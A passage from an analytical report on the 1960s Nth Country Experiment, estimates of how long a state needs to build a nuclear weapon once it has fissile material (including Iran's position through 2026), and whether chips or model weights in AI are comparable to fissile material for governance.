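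The official critique is less encouraging. Eby and Germain recalculated the design with computer programs that the team hadn't been allowed to use, and their results "disagree with both of these numbers". The Energy Department has withheld the numbers. Eby and Germain also wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They seem to have thought the team's estimate was too high, but it's unclear whether they expected a somewhat smaller explosion or hardly any. The Department also blacked out most of their summary and the main conclusions that Frank drew from the experiment.

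In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) argued that it is unwarranted to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He based this mainly on the lack of public evidence, arguing that nothing in the summary report implies that anyone except the three designers expected the bomb to work as planned. He didn't claim to know that it would have failed, but his hunch was a yield of a few kilotons at most, because he doubted that three new PhDs had enough of the necessary skills between them.

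Dobson and Selden were confident that their design was credible without a nuclear test, though they didn't see how a hydrogen bomb design could be. Wellerstein gives a good reason to discount this confidence. American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had checked them against thousands of test explosions, whereas the Livermore team had never seen any of its ideas tested. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the two men were also encouraged by the reactions at their briefings, where civilian officials looked stunned and scientists didn't look surprised. The museum considers the outcome undetermined.

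Students repeated the exercise in the 1970s with less help. The documentary *Plutonium Connection* (Angier, 1975) featured a bomb design by a 20-year-old. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange recalls that John Aristotle Phillips designed a bomb for a Princeton term paper and got an A. People argued for months over whether Phillips's bomb would have worked, but nobody could settle that from the written design alone either.

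### What the 2025 release added

The Energy Department first released the summary report, with heavy cuts, in 1995. In January 2025 the National Security Archive published the 1969 report on what the team and the laboratory did after the imaginary test. Most of its pages are blank, but it contains Frank's remarks on how the laboratory chose the three, his reasons for isolating them, and his estimate of the time spent on paperwork.

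It also bears on Wellerstein's complaint. Frank opened the briefings by explaining which facts about the experiment were secret, and said it was not secret that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had been successful. He was an experienced weapon designer, and his audiences included people at Los Alamos who could have recognised a design that plainly didn't work, so it would have been hard to present one to them as a success. Frank's statement is better evidence than a remark remembered decades later, and it comes from someone other than the three designers.

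Still, Frank didn't define success in the public part of the text. The goal was a *credible* design, and experts might have judged the design credible while expecting a lower yield than the team did. The surviving list of questions from the briefings includes whether the laboratory was surprised at the successful outcome, but Frank's answer isn't public. Most of an epilogue that Selden wrote in March 1969, after almost half a year in Livermore's own weapon design group, isn't public either. By then he could compare what he had worked out from the library with what the professionals knew, so those pages may hold the most useful judgement. The Archive has appealed against the cuts.

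Wellerstein sounded less sceptical in 2025 than he had in 2012. He told Gizmodo that the point of the experiment was that heavy secrecy would not stop a country with only three physics PhDs from designing a weapon, and he found it silly to censor so much of the report. He was more interested in whether the team had rediscovered Los Alamos's route or found a different one, which the redactions also hide.

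The three probably produced a design that specialists took seriously and expected to explode. The size of the expected explosion remains secret, as does the amount of luck or correction a real programme would have needed to achieve it.

### The price of the plutonium

In an appendix to the summary report, C. R. Henry estimated what the imaginary country would have to pay to put the design into production. He called plutonium the major expense. A reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

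The gap between these figures and the design effort is enormous. If "several hundred" means 300, then running the plutonium plants for a single year takes 300 person-years, a hundred times as much labour as the whole design. For money, suppose that each designer cost $50,000 a year with overheads, an invented figure but a generous one for the 1960s:

design: 3 × $50,000 = $150,000

plutonium plants: $60,000,000 ÷ $150,000 = 400 times as much, before any running costs

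This ratio is far higher than the one in the Manhattan Project's accounts, mainly because it sets the material against three people's desk work.

Henry's $60 million was a rough, minimal estimate. He based it on published prices, which ran from $30 million to $45 million for a small plutonium reactor and from $95 million to $135 million for one with ten times the power. He did not account for income from electricity the country might sell. But even if he was wrong by a factor of five, making the plutonium would still cost far more than designing the bomb.

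Henry's appendix is less helpful on time. He expected plutonium production to be the "pacing process", so the weapon factory would usually need only one shift a day. But he was describing a country whose plants were already running, and he didn't estimate how long they would take to build. The design took nearly three years at a relaxed pace. A full-time team could presumably have finished sooner, and could have worked while others built the reactor.

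### What the rules left out

The experiment can show at most that designing a nuclear weapon is a small task. The team never tried to obtain fissile material, because the rules let the team assume they had it, and Henry's estimate came from price lists. Other evidence, such as the budgets of real programmes, is needed to show that producing the material is hard. The experiment is nevertheless often said to show that fissile material is the real barrier. Nautilus draws this conclusion and also claims that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon.

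The experiment also can't show that everything besides the material is easy, because Livermore left most of that work out of the exercise. Nobody made a component, handled plutonium, assembled anything or had to buy parts from a reluctant supplier. Wellerstein regards a design on paper as almost nothing compared with the work of producing the material, making the parts and putting the weapon together without getting killed. Frank made a related point about knowledge, telling his audiences that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints, though many people after the war believed that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper".

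After the attacks of September 2001, some readers applied the result to terrorists. According to the National Security Archive, Selden thought a terrorist group could possibly build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the imaginary country had a treasury, technical departments and the ability to make any part it wanted.

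Henry's appendix gives some idea of the work that the rules left out. He planned a complex of about ten buildings that would make five to ten weapons a year. To save money, he put it inside an existing munitions plant and assumed that the country would import whatever it could buy on the world market. The Energy Department has released the number of staff but not the cost. The complex would need about 400 people, roughly as many as the plutonium plants and more than a hundred times the number who designed the bomb.

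## How much work remains once the material is in hand?

The Nth Country Experiment left out nearly all the work between a paper design and a finished weapon, and Henry's appendix gave staff numbers for that work but no schedule. Harney, Brown and three colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School produced a schedule in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (2006). They treated a secret weapons programme as an ordinary industrial project and estimated how soon it could finish, both for a state that makes its own fissile material and for one that steals it.

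### A project of 200 tasks

Their model contains about 200 tasks, from diverting uranium ore concentrate to completing a first batch of six weapons, and about 600 links showing which tasks depend on others. It finds the critical path and speeds up tasks along it until resources run out.

Speeding up a task costs extra. Suppose a task normally takes time N and normally uses an amount b of some resource. If F is the fastest possible time and T is the time the state chooses, the task uses

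b × [1 + (a − 1) × (N − T) / (N − F)]

where a is a penalty for haste that depends on the resource. For scientists and engineers a is 1.2, so a task that needs 10 of them at the normal pace needs 12 at the fastest pace and 11 halfway between. No amount of money brings a task below F.

| Starting position | Weeks to the first weapons | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own material on a budget of $190 million | 338 | 6.5 |
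| The same, with all resources doubled | 260 | 5 |
| Already has uranium ready to enrich and a prototype centrifuge process | 216 | 4.2 |
| Steals enough highly enriched uranium for all six weapons | 208 | 4 |

The thief skips the whole business of enrichment and still needs four years:

time saved: 338 − 208 = 130 weeks

share of the project: 130 ÷ 338 = 38 percent

By Harney and colleagues' figures, a state that has stolen fissile material still has 62 percent of the schedule ahead of it, although they observe that some people regard such a state as almost equivalent to one with a deliverable weapon. Stealing the material does save more time than doubling every resource, which shortens the schedule by only 78 weeks.

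The 130 weeks are the time saved, and making the material can take much longer. If the state could do all the weapon work while it was producing the material, production would take 130 weeks longer than the weapon work. Production would take 130 weeks in total only if the two had to be done one after the other.

The state with the prototype centrifuges finishes eight weeks after the thief, so stealing material would save it almost no time. It still has to build a full plant and enrich its uranium, but it can apparently do nearly all of that during the years it needs for the weapon anyway.

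Export controls can still delay someone who has stolen the uranium. In the stolen-uranium case, one purchase has 24 weeks of slack, so a 30-week delay by suppliers would make the first weapons six weeks late.

### A small budget and careful engineers

Harney and colleagues imagined a state that has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The state works in secret, already produces uranium ore concentrate, and settles for a simple uranium weapon. It has at most 10,000 months of work by scientists and engineers, or about 130 people for the project's full six and a half years.

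These are modest resources. Wartime spending at Los Alamos alone came to more than $1.1 billion in 2012 prices, several times the imaginary state's total budget. A government that spent that much might finish the weapon work much sooner than in the model.

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, finds that Harney and colleagues erred in both directions in their time estimates. They took their durations from American experience and so assumed competent managers, which would make the estimates too short for many newcomers. They also assumed that the state would test as carefully and seek the same high reliability as the United States did during the Cold War. A government in a hurry could skip much of that, and Sagan thinks this assumption makes the estimates "much too long". He finds it hard to say which error is larger. He also objects that the model includes no head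 start for the state, although a real government might do most of the weapon work in secret before it had any material.

In *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), which Sagan reviews, Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues gave a far shorter estimate of the remaining work. They listed nine countries with access to weapons material, including Japan, West Germany and Canada, and thought each could test a bomb within one year if it did the remaining steps in parallel. Countries with a reactor but no separated plutonium would need four years, and those starting from nothing would need at least six.

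Wohlstetter's team also relied on American experience, but its figure for the remaining work is a quarter of Harney's later one. The two teams considered different kinds of states. Most of Wohlstetter's nine were rich industrial countries, and each had to make only one device, while Harney's state was short of money, hiding from inspectors, and making six.

### From first material to first test

Several early nuclear powers went from material to test even faster than Wohlstetter's team expected. *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of China's production of highly enriched uranium to 1964, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October that year. The American, Soviet and British intervals were similar, but the French and Indian ones were longer.

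| State | First weapons material | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | February 1945, when plutonium from Hanford reached Los Alamos | July 1945 | under 6 months |
| Soviet Union | early 1949 | August 1949 | under 8 months |
| Britain | early 1952 | October 1952 | under 10 months |
| China | 1964 | October 1964 | under 10 months |
| France | 1958 | February 1960 | 1 to 2 years |
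| India | mid-1960s | May 1974 | about 9 years |

These intervals begin when each state first obtained fissile material. A state then needs time to accumulate enough for a bomb, so the wait between having enough and testing was even shorter.

The long intervals are harder to interpret. North Korea had separated some plutonium by 2001 but didn't test a weapon until 2006. Sagan warns against treating such gaps as purely technical, because some governments were racing for a bomb while others were undecided or only wanted the option of building one. Many countries have no firm dates.

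The four years in the model and the few months in history don't conflict, because they are measured from different starting points. Harney and colleagues estimated how long a programme would take if it were given the material at the start, while the dates of first tests show how long programmes took once they had made their own. The invented programme, with 6 years of work on the material and 4 on the other parts, needs 4.5 years in the first case. In the second, it finishes the other parts before the material is ready, so the weapon follows half a year after the material.

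So the short historical intervals are poor evidence that weapon work is quick. They show only that it finished soon after the material was ready. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and had been working for almost two years when the first plutonium arrived from Hanford.

Later programmes had even more time to prepare. Sagan reproduces figures from *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis*, a 2005 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that covers both failed and successful efforts. Of 18 countries interested in centrifuges, seven produced material, and they took 14 years on average to make significant quantities. The average for separating plutonium was 10 years. Sagan doubts that these averages predict much, since they mix rich countries with poor ones and early programmes with later ones that faced stricter export controls. But a weapon team that had to wait a decade or more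 for material could work slowly without delaying the bomb.

A government that suddenly obtains fissile material, having done no weapon work, needs perhaps one to four years to build a weapon, while one that has prepared in secret may need only months. Outsiders who can see the material but not the laboratories will have trouble telling whether a government has prepared.

### Skill and management

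Some scholars think schedules like these understate the weapon work because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which documents can't convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be "uninvented". If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

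The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence that designing and building a bomb is difficult. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. By June 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and it set out to copy the design. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

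The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. In those four years the Soviets also had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. They tested a bomb within eight months of producing their first plutonium, so the designers can't have held the programme up by much. The designers may have struggled for years to recreate skills that Fuchs's papers didn't convey, but for most of that time they were waiting for plutonium anyway.

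Tacit knowledge matters for producing the material too. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves even though the engineers had all the parts and plenty of written information. The cause was a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. Iran lost a number of machines and, Carrigan thinks, probably some weeks in finding it.

States usually get such skills by training their own people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapon scientists would go to work for countries such as Libya or North Korea, and funded efforts to keep them at home. The exodus never happened. Carrigan finds that successful weapon programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads trained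 at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. If that is the normal route, a lack of tacit knowledge is more likely to delay a patient state than to stop it.

The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a first weapon requires much less than a modern one. The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore worked with programs of up to a million lines of code, and insisted that the software couldn't replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had that judgement in full, but a new nuclear state doesn't need to match them. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that nothing in their research rules out a "crude nuclear device" made "reasonably quickly" by people willing to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent, and the small staff of its weapons site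 is consistent with that view.

Management may be a bigger obstacle than skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists institutions that can run a large construction project among the prerequisites for a bomb, alongside physicists and enriched uranium. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose theory Sagan discusses, expects regimes built around one ruler's personal power to take longer to build a bomb and to fail more often. In Romania, the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the programme and hired scientists largely based on whether they would promote her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser underfunded the programme partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival.

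Sagan calls the theory promising but points to two cases that don't fit it well. North Korea was badly governed, yet it produced plutonium under sanctions and tested a bomb. Iraq's leadership was corrupt and so frightening that officials exaggerated their progress, yet after the 1991 war inspectors found its programme much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Bad management clearly can ruin a programme, but outsiders can't count on that happening. It can also ruin the production of material as well as the weapon work that follows, and Romania and Libya failed without producing enough material for a bomb.

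### Iran since June 2025

By 2025 Iran had nearly solved the material problem but, as far as outsiders could tell, had not finished a weapon. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran's stockpile included about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Scientific American reports that the IAEA thought this would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment.

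In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they began a second, longer campaign. Published estimates of how far Iran was from a weapon before and after the first strikes range from 15 days to more than a year. The estimates come from CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*, Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) and Vesti.az's *Президент США* (2026), a Russian-language news report on a speech by President Trump.

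| Whose estimate | Period | Time needed | For what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service | before June 2025 | 15 days | a crude device | CSIS |
| US intelligence | before June 2025 | 1–2 weeks for the uranium, at least 3 months for the weapon | a deliverable weapon | CSIS |
| US intelligence | before June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | uranium and a bomb | Reuters |
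| Outside experts | December 2024 | several months to more than a year | a warhead and its delivery system | USIP |
| US intelligence | after June 2025 | 9 months to a year | uranium and a bomb | Reuters |
| President Trump | February 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks, perhaps less | a nuclear weapon | Vesti.az |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what analysts count as a finished weapon. According to CSIS, the Israeli and American figures differ because US analysts usually mean a weapon that Iran could deliver. Estimates for Japan vary for the same reason. Outside observers often give it six months to a year, but an internal government study reportedly estimated three to five years because it included the time needed to expand Japan's plants and make a warhead small enough for a missile.

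Analysts also disagree about how much of the weapon work Iran has already done. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, says Iran received several foreign designs between 1999 and 2003, refined them and settled on a final version. The Congressional Research Service reads the IAEA's reports as indicating that Iran does not yet have a viable design. The State Department's 2022 estimate of a year explicitly included time for Iran to fill "assessed knowledge gaps". Analysts who think those gaps are small will estimate months rather than a year.

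Iran's earlier weapons work probably also explains why even the longest of these estimates is far below the 216 weeks that Harney and colleagues calculated, with Iran in mind, for a hypothetical state with a prototype centrifuge process. Iran had run a weapons programme until 2003, whereas the hypothetical state had done no weapons work. The calculation was also for six weapons, while the intelligence agencies were estimating how long a single bomb would take.

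President Trump's figure is the hardest to defend. By February 2026, the three enrichment plants Iran was known to have been operating had been out of action for eight months, and his own intelligence agencies put Iran nine months to a year away. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the claim a lie. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation specialist, told Scientific American there was "no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon".

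The intelligence estimates suggest that the strikes changed which task takes longest. Before June 2025, weapon work accounted for nearly all of the three to six months. The bombing added roughly six months to the total, and Reuters' sources didn't break down the new figure. If the weapon work would take as long as before, the extra months must come from recovering the uranium and enriching it without the old plants, which makes the material the slower part again. The strikes may also have set back the weapon work, in which case the two tasks could take about equally long.

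The second campaign left the estimate unchanged, partly because it concentrated on conventional military targets. Reuters infers that a significant further delay may require destroying or removing the remaining stockpile. Official descriptions of the damage vary more than the intelligence estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* quotes two US strategy documents, one saying that the 2025 strikes "significantly degraded" Iran's programme and the other that they "obliterated" it.

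All these timelines start from a decision to build a weapon, which Iran had apparently not made. An analyst interviewed in RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026) considered that political decision more critical than the material. The head of the IAEA said in March 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of a structured weapons programme in June 2025. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons.

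Nobody outside Iran can now check the material either. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency was still asking to return in November. Araghchi has said the enriched uranium lies under rubble and Iran has no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials both say enrichment has not resumed.

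Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency said in November it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. If the plant works and Iran can reach its stockpile, enriching the uranium might again take only weeks, and the time to a bomb would depend on work on the weapon itself, which inspectors are even less likely to see.

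## What in AI has been compared to fissile material?

Writers on AI policy have looked for something in AI that governments could monitor and withhold as they do fissile material. Most have chosen computing power ("compute"), which specialised chips provide. Others have compared chips or models to finished bombs. No published source appears to explicitly compare a model's weights to fissile material and its scaffold to the weapon's design, though one well-known diagram comes close to making the comparison for weights.

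*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. They deal with four problems: how to handle a powerful technology in its first years, how rival states compete over it, which international bodies and agreements could govern it, and how a country should regulate its safety at home. Fissile material comes up mainly in the works on rivalry and on international agreements. When these works recommend that governments control a physical input, it is usually chips.

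The 43 works don't show how many AI researchers accept the comparison, because Hatz searched for works that used the nuclear precedent. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, which would tend to exclude short critiques.

### From ore to model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares producing AI models with producing enriched uranium, step by step, in an appendix. Fabricating chips from raw materials corresponds to mining uranium ore and milling it into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. Using the chips to train a model corresponds to enrichment. The trained model, which ends up below or above some level of capability, corresponds to the enriched uranium, which is either low-enriched or highly enriched.

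Sastry and colleagues chose these pairs because every step is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor it. Both chains also end in something with safe and harmful uses, although enriched uranium has far fewer uses than a capable model. The diagram reappears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for new international AI institutions.

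But Sastry and colleagues point out in a footnote that the diagram puts chips in an odd place. The uranium that enters an enrichment plant becomes the product, whereas a chip doesn't become part of a model. Chips are used to train one model and can then be used to train another. The material that training processes is data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre with thousands of chips is more like an enrichment plant.

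| Uranium chain | AI counterpart in the diagram | AI counterpart after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium that enters the plant | Chips | Training data |
| Centrifuge | None | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | None | Data centre |
| Enrichment | Training | Training |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model |

The correction also makes chip fabrication resemble making centrifuges more than mining uranium. Sastry and colleagues don't discuss this implication, since their subject is the control of chips. With or without the correction, the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium, and a trained model is essentially its weights. This is the closest published support for treating weights as the fissile material of AI. The chain ends at the trained model, with no step for designing or building a weapon, so it doesn't support comparing the scaffold to the weapon's design.

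Training also lacks the fixed scale that enrichment has. A weapon requires a certain percentage of uranium-235, which inspectors can measure and which stays the same even when better centrifuges make enrichment cheaper. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. A law with a fixed compute threshold would therefore fail to cover a growing share of the models with that ability.

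### Chips, secrets and finished bombs

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" for two reasons. Making chips, like enriching uranium, takes intricate manufacturing and a lot of resources. Compute also largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. As evidence, they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into models and their scores on standard tests, and add that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

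They would guard weights too, but for a different reason. They class weights and research ideas as sensitive information, alongside nuclear weapon designs and instructions for making biological weapons. They warn that such information is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. This likens weights to weapon designs, whereas the diagram by Sastry and colleagues likens them to nuclear material. Weights resemble both, because producing them takes an industrial effort, as enriching uranium does, but the finished product is a file, like a blueprint.

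The choice matters because someone who obtains a leaked blueprint still has most of the work to do. Libya had design documents for a bomb and never came close to having one. Sastry and colleagues draw the same lesson from nuclear history, but argue that weights are different because someone with moderate skill in machine learning who downloads them can skip the huge amount of computing that training requires. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to this. The nearest is probably the imaginary state in Harney and colleagues' project model that steals its enriched uranium and never has to build an enrichment plant. Unlike that uranium, which can supply only one programme, a published model can be used by anyone who copies it.

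In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that advanced chips are comparable to fissile material but trained models are not. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, large AI models need advanced chips, and few actors have enough of either. By their account, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. They therefore think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models. But they expect it to be next to impossible to stop a finished model from spreading, because it is software.

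Prominent people in AI have also compared chips and models to nuclear weapons themselves. In January 2026, according to NDTV, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, strongly opposes publishing the weights of AI models, according to Research & Development World. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that he compared the open release of large models to letting people "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops.

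These remarks are warnings about danger and help little in working out which part of AI is hard to obtain. A bomb is a finished product, whereas a chip does nothing dangerous until someone has a capable model to run on it. The comparison with fissile material is supposed to clarify how much work lies between a published model and a harmful use.

### The dispute over excludability

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nothing in AI is comparable to fissile material, because AI has no input that its owners can reliably keep from others. The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the product elsewhere. It accepts that chips come closest. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American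 company Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly taken Nvidia's chips to China on a large scale despite export controls, Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware.

The nuclear case doesn't meet this argument's standard either. The article treats enriched uranium and plutonium as scarce minerals, but both are manufactured. Khan's network sold enrichment technology despite export controls, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could now build centrifuges without help. If some smuggling and the prospect of home-made substitutes were enough to rule out chips, they would also rule out enrichment technology.

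Chips may even be easier to withhold than centrifuge parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the list, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, such as ASML. Its machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer can't quickly replace them.

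China is the hardest case for this view. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called it "a lousy analogy" and said of the Chinese, "it's a chip that they can make themselves". Huang said the Chinese company Huawei had shipped millions of chips. He said China could make up for the lower performance of older chips by connecting large numbers of them, and had plenty of energy to run them. He also thought most advances in AI had come from algorithms. Patel replied that Huawei's chip had between a third and a half of the performance of one of Nvidia's, and that founders of Chinese AI companies said they were short of compute.

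Huang's company loses sales when governments treat chips like uranium, so he has a reason to dislike the comparison. His factual claim is compatible with Patel's, though. If a Chinese chip does a half to a third of the work, a Chinese developer needs two or three times as many:

1 ÷ (1/2) = 2 chips

1 ÷ (1/3) = 3 chips

Export controls then make AI development more expensive, and slower if Chinese factories can't keep up, but they don't prevent it. Few other countries have an industry that could do the same. China's example is weak evidence about whether a small state or a terrorist group could get around the controls, and Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep advanced chips from those actors.

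The AI Frontiers article raises a better objection, based on thresholds. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, at least until some future superintelligence gives its owner a lasting lead, so no amount of compute is equivalent to the uranium needed for one bomb. Patel also sees no key threshold, but he draws the opposite policy lesson, that every sale matters if any additional compute helps to train a better model. But without a threshold, nobody can calculate a breakout time for AI like the one American negotiators used with Iran.

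### Chips, weights, data and knowledge against six properties

Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear analogy often demand more similarity than it needs. She finds it useful in three ways, even if the technologies differ greatly. First, it offers concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues turned into a scheme where rival states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed this plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Third, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

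That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. But the similarities do matter for the claim that weights are the hard part of an AI agent and the scaffold the easy part, because that claim is factual.

Sastry and colleagues rated chips, data, algorithms and trained models as high, medium or low on how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily an owner can exclude others, and how concentrated their supply is. Those ratings fill three rows of the table. The verdicts in the other three rows follow from what each item does during and after training.

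| Property of fissile material | Chips | Weights | Training data | Algorithmic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the result | Yes | Yes | For training only | Mainly for training |
| Costly to make | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Made by few | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Physically detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Used up or tied to one place | Tied to one place | No | No | No |

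An AI system needs both weights and chips to run, but running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that one copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips, while training a frontier model took thousands. Someone who has the weights doesn't need the training data or most of the knowledge of how to train a model, just as a thief with enriched uranium doesn't need ore or centrifuge engineers.

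Model weights are **costly to make** because training them takes a lot of compute. The cost of data varies. Developers can collect much of it from the internet, but they also pay people to label examples and grade models' answers, an industry worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023. The main cost of algorithmic knowledge is skilled labour. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, using about as much data and compute as earlier work.

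**Made by few.** TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. Trained models rate highly on this criterion only at the frontier, where Sastry and colleagues counted tens of organisations. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that anyone could download many models one generation behind the best, whereas governments do not give away uranium enriched to just below weapons grade.

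**Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and can usually expel a hacker who has been using it remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that report their location and stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden country, a form of control that has never been possible with uranium. Weights, data and algorithms are excludable only while their owners keep them secret, so the "medium" rating averages two very different conditions. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict a new encryption algorithm called RSA. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies could protect weights against terrorists but not, in practice, against the most capable states.

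**Physically detectable.** Large groups of chips use a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in units of eight that each draw 10.2 kilowatts:

20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 = 25,500 kilowatts, or about 25 megawatts

This leaves out cooling, networking and storage. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* illustrated the point with a photograph of a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside a nuclear power station. A campus like that is far easier to find than a centrifuge plant the size of a school cafeteria. But customs officers can't find small shipments of chips with the instruments that detect nuclear material, because chips aren't radioactive. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show which models are inside.

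**Used up or tied to one place.** A chip busy with one user's work can't do another's at the same time. But the work doesn't use it up, so it can train one model after another, which again makes it more like a centrifuge than the material in a bomb. Weights, data and algorithms can be in any number of places at once.

Chips have nearly all six properties, so it makes sense that people who want to restrict AI development concentrate on them. Weights resemble fissile material in being necessary, expensive to make and produced by only a few makers, but they are only partly excludable and have neither of the two physical properties. A government trying to stop a rival from training a frontier model would have to keep the rival from getting thousands of chips. Someone who wants to turn an existing model into an agent needs the weights and perhaps a few dozen chips, which controls designed to find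 large data centres would probably never detect.

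## How hard is it to obtain a frontier model?

An organisation that wants a frontier model can train its own or obtain one that someone else has trained. Either way, it then needs chips to run the model. The costs differ by factors of thousands. The final training run alone for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model that is, by one measure, about half a year behind the frontier is free to download, and a server that can run it rents for about what a skilled employee earns.

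### What training costs

AI companies rarely publish what a model cost them, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computing used to train it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run over time, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, computing and spending in AI. A decade ago the record was under a million dollars. It is now in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times what it was in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

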